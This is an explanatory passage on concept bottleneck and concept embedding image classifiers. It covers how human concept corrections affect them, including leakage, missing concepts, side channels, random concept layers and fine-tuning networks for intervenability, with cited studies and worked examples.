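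IntCEM, the model that *Learning to Receive Help* introduces, is a concept embedding model that practises receiving corrections during training. As in other models of this type, a correction selects one of a concept's two vectors, v⁺ or v⁻. For each training image, the program

1. corrects each concept with a probability of 25%;
2. corrects up to six more, which a small network chooses one at a time;
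3. computes the class error before and after the corrections in step 2, and gives the later error more weight.

The combined error is

(error before + γᵀ × error after) / (1 + γᵀ)

where T is the number of corrections in step 2 and γ is 1.1. After six corrections, the second error counts about 1.8 times as much as the first. The small network learns to imitate a perfect chooser, which picks the concept whose true value would raise the probability of the correct class most. After training, it can suggest which concept a person should check next.

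Without corrections, IntCEM variants reached 76.2% to 78.0% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary concept embedding model. Correcting about a quarter of the concepts at random raised accuracy by roughly 10 points. After many corrections, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts outperformed the ordinary model, even when the perfect rule chose the ordinary model's concepts. Simulating corrections makes training take longer.

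A model can respond well to corrections and still leak. The researchers detected more leakage in IntCEM than in concept bottleneck models or ordinary concept embedding models, and they suggest that leakage may be healthy in this kind of model. Writing in a 1 erases the extra information, but selecting v⁺ doesn't, because that vector comes from the image and can still carry the information. The penalty of Galliamov and colleagues lowered IntCEM's OIS from 8.7 to 6.1, which is still higher than the 4.7 of an ordinary joint model without any penalty.

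Parisini and colleagues found a related effect in ordinary concept embedding models. On CUB and the artificial table, v⁺ contained more information about the class when the concept was truly present, and v⁻ when it was truly absent. They found no such effect on three other datasets. Where the effect occurs, a correct edit selects the vector that is more informative about the class, so accuracy can improve even if the concept itself contributes little.

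*Learning to Receive Help* reports that IntCEM responds more strongly to any edit, including a deliberately misleading one. A person's mistakes therefore matter more in such a model.

### Missing concepts

In the zebra model, horses and donkeys have the same values for all four concepts: both have hooves and a plain coat, and neither has stripes or a long neck. Once a person has corrected every concept, every photograph of either animal has the same list of concept values, p, and the same class scores, pW + b, so the model gives them all the same answer. With 50 photographs of each animal, at least 50 of the 100 answers must be wrong. As with the gulls and terns, editing the matrix can't separate the two classes, and neither can using a non-linear label predictor.

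If the concept set is incomplete, horses and donkeys may have the same correct concept values. The model may still tell them apart by differences in their predicted activations. Each correct edit makes one more activation the same for both animals, so corrections can erase the only information that separated the classes.

In Shin and colleagues' tests on artificial data, correcting the concepts reduced the error to zero when all the relevant ones were available, but the error stayed at around 13% when half were hidden. Parisini and colleagues found that removing a large share of CUB's concepts lowered the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concept values from 100% to 83.6%. For 18 concepts describing skin lesions, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 84.0%. Models trained on the reduced lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons, and a higher λ was generally not enough to prevent the leakage.

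They also give a hypothetical medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model learns in training to encode some information about spread in the activation for aggressiveness, a doctor who corrects that activation also changes the information about spread.

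Developers can check for missing concepts before they build a model. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors, from linear to complex, on the true concept values alone. If even the complex predictors perform poorly, the concept list is incomplete. The remedy is to add the missing concept, which takes annotations and training.

### Side channels

The hybrid model by Yuksekgonul and colleagues has a side channel, a second path to the class scores that bypasses the concepts:

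s = cW + b + r

Here r contains points for each class that come straight from the image's features. The side channel can learn to separate horses from donkeys, so the model no longer has to encode that information in the hooves activation. Sinha and Zhang describe a design of this kind that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022 to reduce leakage.

The side channel can keep the answer wrong after a person corrects a concept, because the correction doesn't change r. In the earlier example of the zebra with faint stripes, "horse" led by 0.6 points and the stripes activation had to rise by more than 0.3. If the side channel also matches the photograph to a horse and adds 1 point to "horse", the lead is 1.6 and the activation has to rise by more than 0.8. It starts at 0.3 and can rise by only 0.7, so the answer remains "horse" even though the person is right about the stripes.

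The class error doesn't limit how large r can grow. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may rely on the side channel so heavily that it becomes equivalent to an ordinary network. Concept embeddings carry a similar risk because their vectors can hold information about unannotated concepts. In tests that Parisini and colleagues cite, concept embedding models kept essentially the same accuracy on CUB after researchers removed up to 90% of the annotated concepts.

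### Random concepts

Shi and colleagues point out that a fitted matrix can be accurate even with random concepts, if there are at least as many concepts as features. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove this in *VLG-CBM* and calculate how much is lost with fewer concepts.

Let φ be the d features of an image, v the weights that an ordinary classifier gives them for one class, and R a random matrix that turns them into k "concept activations" φR. A label predictor with weights w computes

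φRw

which is the same as applying the weights Rw directly to the features. The best it can do is to choose w so that Rw comes as close to v as possible. Every such Rw is a combination of the k columns of R, so it lies in a random k-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional feature space. No direction is favoured, so on average the slice captures a share k/d of the squared length of v and misses the rest. This gives

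expected squared error ≤ M × (1 − k/d) × ‖v‖²

where M is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random concepts miss half of the squared length on average, and 512 miss nothing.

Srivastava and colleagues compared such random layers with trained ones. They also limited how many concepts each class could use, because the proof assumes that the label predictor can use all of them. The averages below cover six limits, from 5 to 30 concepts per class.

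| Data | Concepts per class | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 5 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| CUB | Average, 5 to 30 | 73.44% | 69.11% | 75.82% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| ImageNet | Average, 5 to 30 | 61.97% | 67.92% | 73.98% |

On ImageNet, the random layer does poorly when limited to five concepts. On CUB, it is still more accurate under that limit than a model that uses named concepts from a language model. So good accuracy, even with a short list of concepts, is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything.

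Correcting "striped" in a random layer replaces an arbitrary mixture of features with another number. The class scores still change by the amount in the "striped" row of the matrix, but that fitted row has nothing to do with stripes, and editing activations cannot fix that.

VLG-CBM addresses the problem in training. An object detector searches each training image for concepts that a language model listed for the image's class, and the concept layer learns from what the detector finds. Training also uses image crops that contain just one detected concept. The limit of five concepts per class makes the model easier to inspect. On CUB, deleting all but the five largest entries for each class changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, compared with 49.21% for the label-free model without a limit. A person who checked only the label-free model's top five concepts could find them all correct and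 still miss whatever had decided the answer.

### Looking at the wrong part of the image

A concept predictor that usually gives the right value may still get it from the wrong part of the image. Sinha and Zhang describe two studies of this. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) made saliency maps for individual concepts and found that the maps also highlighted irrelevant areas such as the background. Raman and colleagues (2024) covered the part of the image that contained a concept, and the models still predicted values for it.

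The usual preparation of CUB encourages concept predictors to infer concepts that are not visible in the image. It uses a majority vote to give every image of a species the same concept labels, so every crow is labelled as having a black wing, even one whose wing is behind a branch. A concept predictor can get such an image right only by inferring the wing colour from the rest of the picture, for instance by recognising the species first.

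A single mistake can make several concepts wrong at once, so correcting one of them may not fix the answer. Suppose a model mistakes a shaded zebra for a horse because of its outline, and predicts a plain coat to match. Its activations are 0.9 for hooves, 0 for stripes, 1 for plain coat and 0.1 for long neck, so "horse" scores 2.9 and "zebra" 0.9. Correcting stripes to 1 only produces a tie at 2.9, because plain coat, which came from the same mistake, is still at 1. A person has to correct both concepts, or rely on propagation to correct the second.

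### Making an ordinary network respond to corrections

An end-to-end network has no concept activations to edit. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose editing its inner activations instead, in three steps:

1. Train a probe to predict the concepts from the inner activations z, using a small set of images with concept labels.
2. When a person supplies concept values, search for new activations z′ that are close to z but from which the probe predicts those values.
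3. Run the rest of the network on z′.

If the probe is linear and the person corrects one concept, the search moves z along a single direction a, given by the probe's weights. If the remaining layers are linear too, with weights v for a class, a move of size t changes that class's score by

t × (a · v)

The probe can predict a concept well even when a and v are at right angles. The network then encodes the concept but doesn't use it to predict the class, so correcting the concept doesn't change the answer.

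Laguna and colleagues found something similar with chest x-rays. The task was to say whether an x-ray showed any abnormal finding, and most of the concepts were individual findings, such as a fracture. Confirming that one of these is present nearly determines the answer, yet the ordinary networks did not benefit from corrections.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned them for what they call intervenability, the average of

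class error before a correction − class error after it

Fine-tuning adjusts only the layers after z, so that they classify well from the corrected activations. On the x-rays, the fine-tuned networks improved with corrections and outperformed a jointly trained concept bottleneck model. They were also slightly better without corrections. AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random abnormal x-ray above a random normal one, was 0.808 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.789 before and 0.765 for the concept bottleneck model. On artificial data, fine-tuning worked even with 0.5% of the original labelled validation images.

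The method also helped when the artificial data lacked some relevant concepts, because z still contained other information about the image. On the same data, correcting concepts made a post-hoc concept bottleneck model worse, even with a side channel added. But a network that keeps this other information has no true bottleneck, and a person can't trace its answer to the concepts alone.

### Which faults can a person repair?

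A developer with annotated test images can find out where a model's errors come from by setting every concept to its true value and measuring class accuracy. She then compares that accuracy with the accuracy of a new label predictor trained only on true concept values.

If the two are about equal and both are high, most of the errors were in the activations. A person can fix these errors by editing the activations one image at a time.

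If the original model does much worse, its label predictor depends on something that the true concept values don't contain. A person can fix a single bad entry by hand, such as the 2 that "zebra" got for an upright mane. If the dependence is spread across the whole matrix, the developer has to refit the matrix on true values. Refitting requires only a table of concepts and classes, not images, but it may lower accuracy on photographs whose predicted concepts nobody corrects.

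If the new label predictor also does badly, either it is too simple for the task or the concepts are incomplete. A more flexible predictor can solve the first problem, but it needs training. If the concepts are incomplete, no edit to the existing activations or matrix will help.

The test overwrites every activation, so it can't check the concept predictor. The developer can check the predictor by comparing its predictions with the annotations, and then covering the relevant area of an image to see whether the activation changes. If "striped" stays at 0.9 with the whole coat covered, the fault is in the predictor's trained weights, and a person can only correct its outputs.
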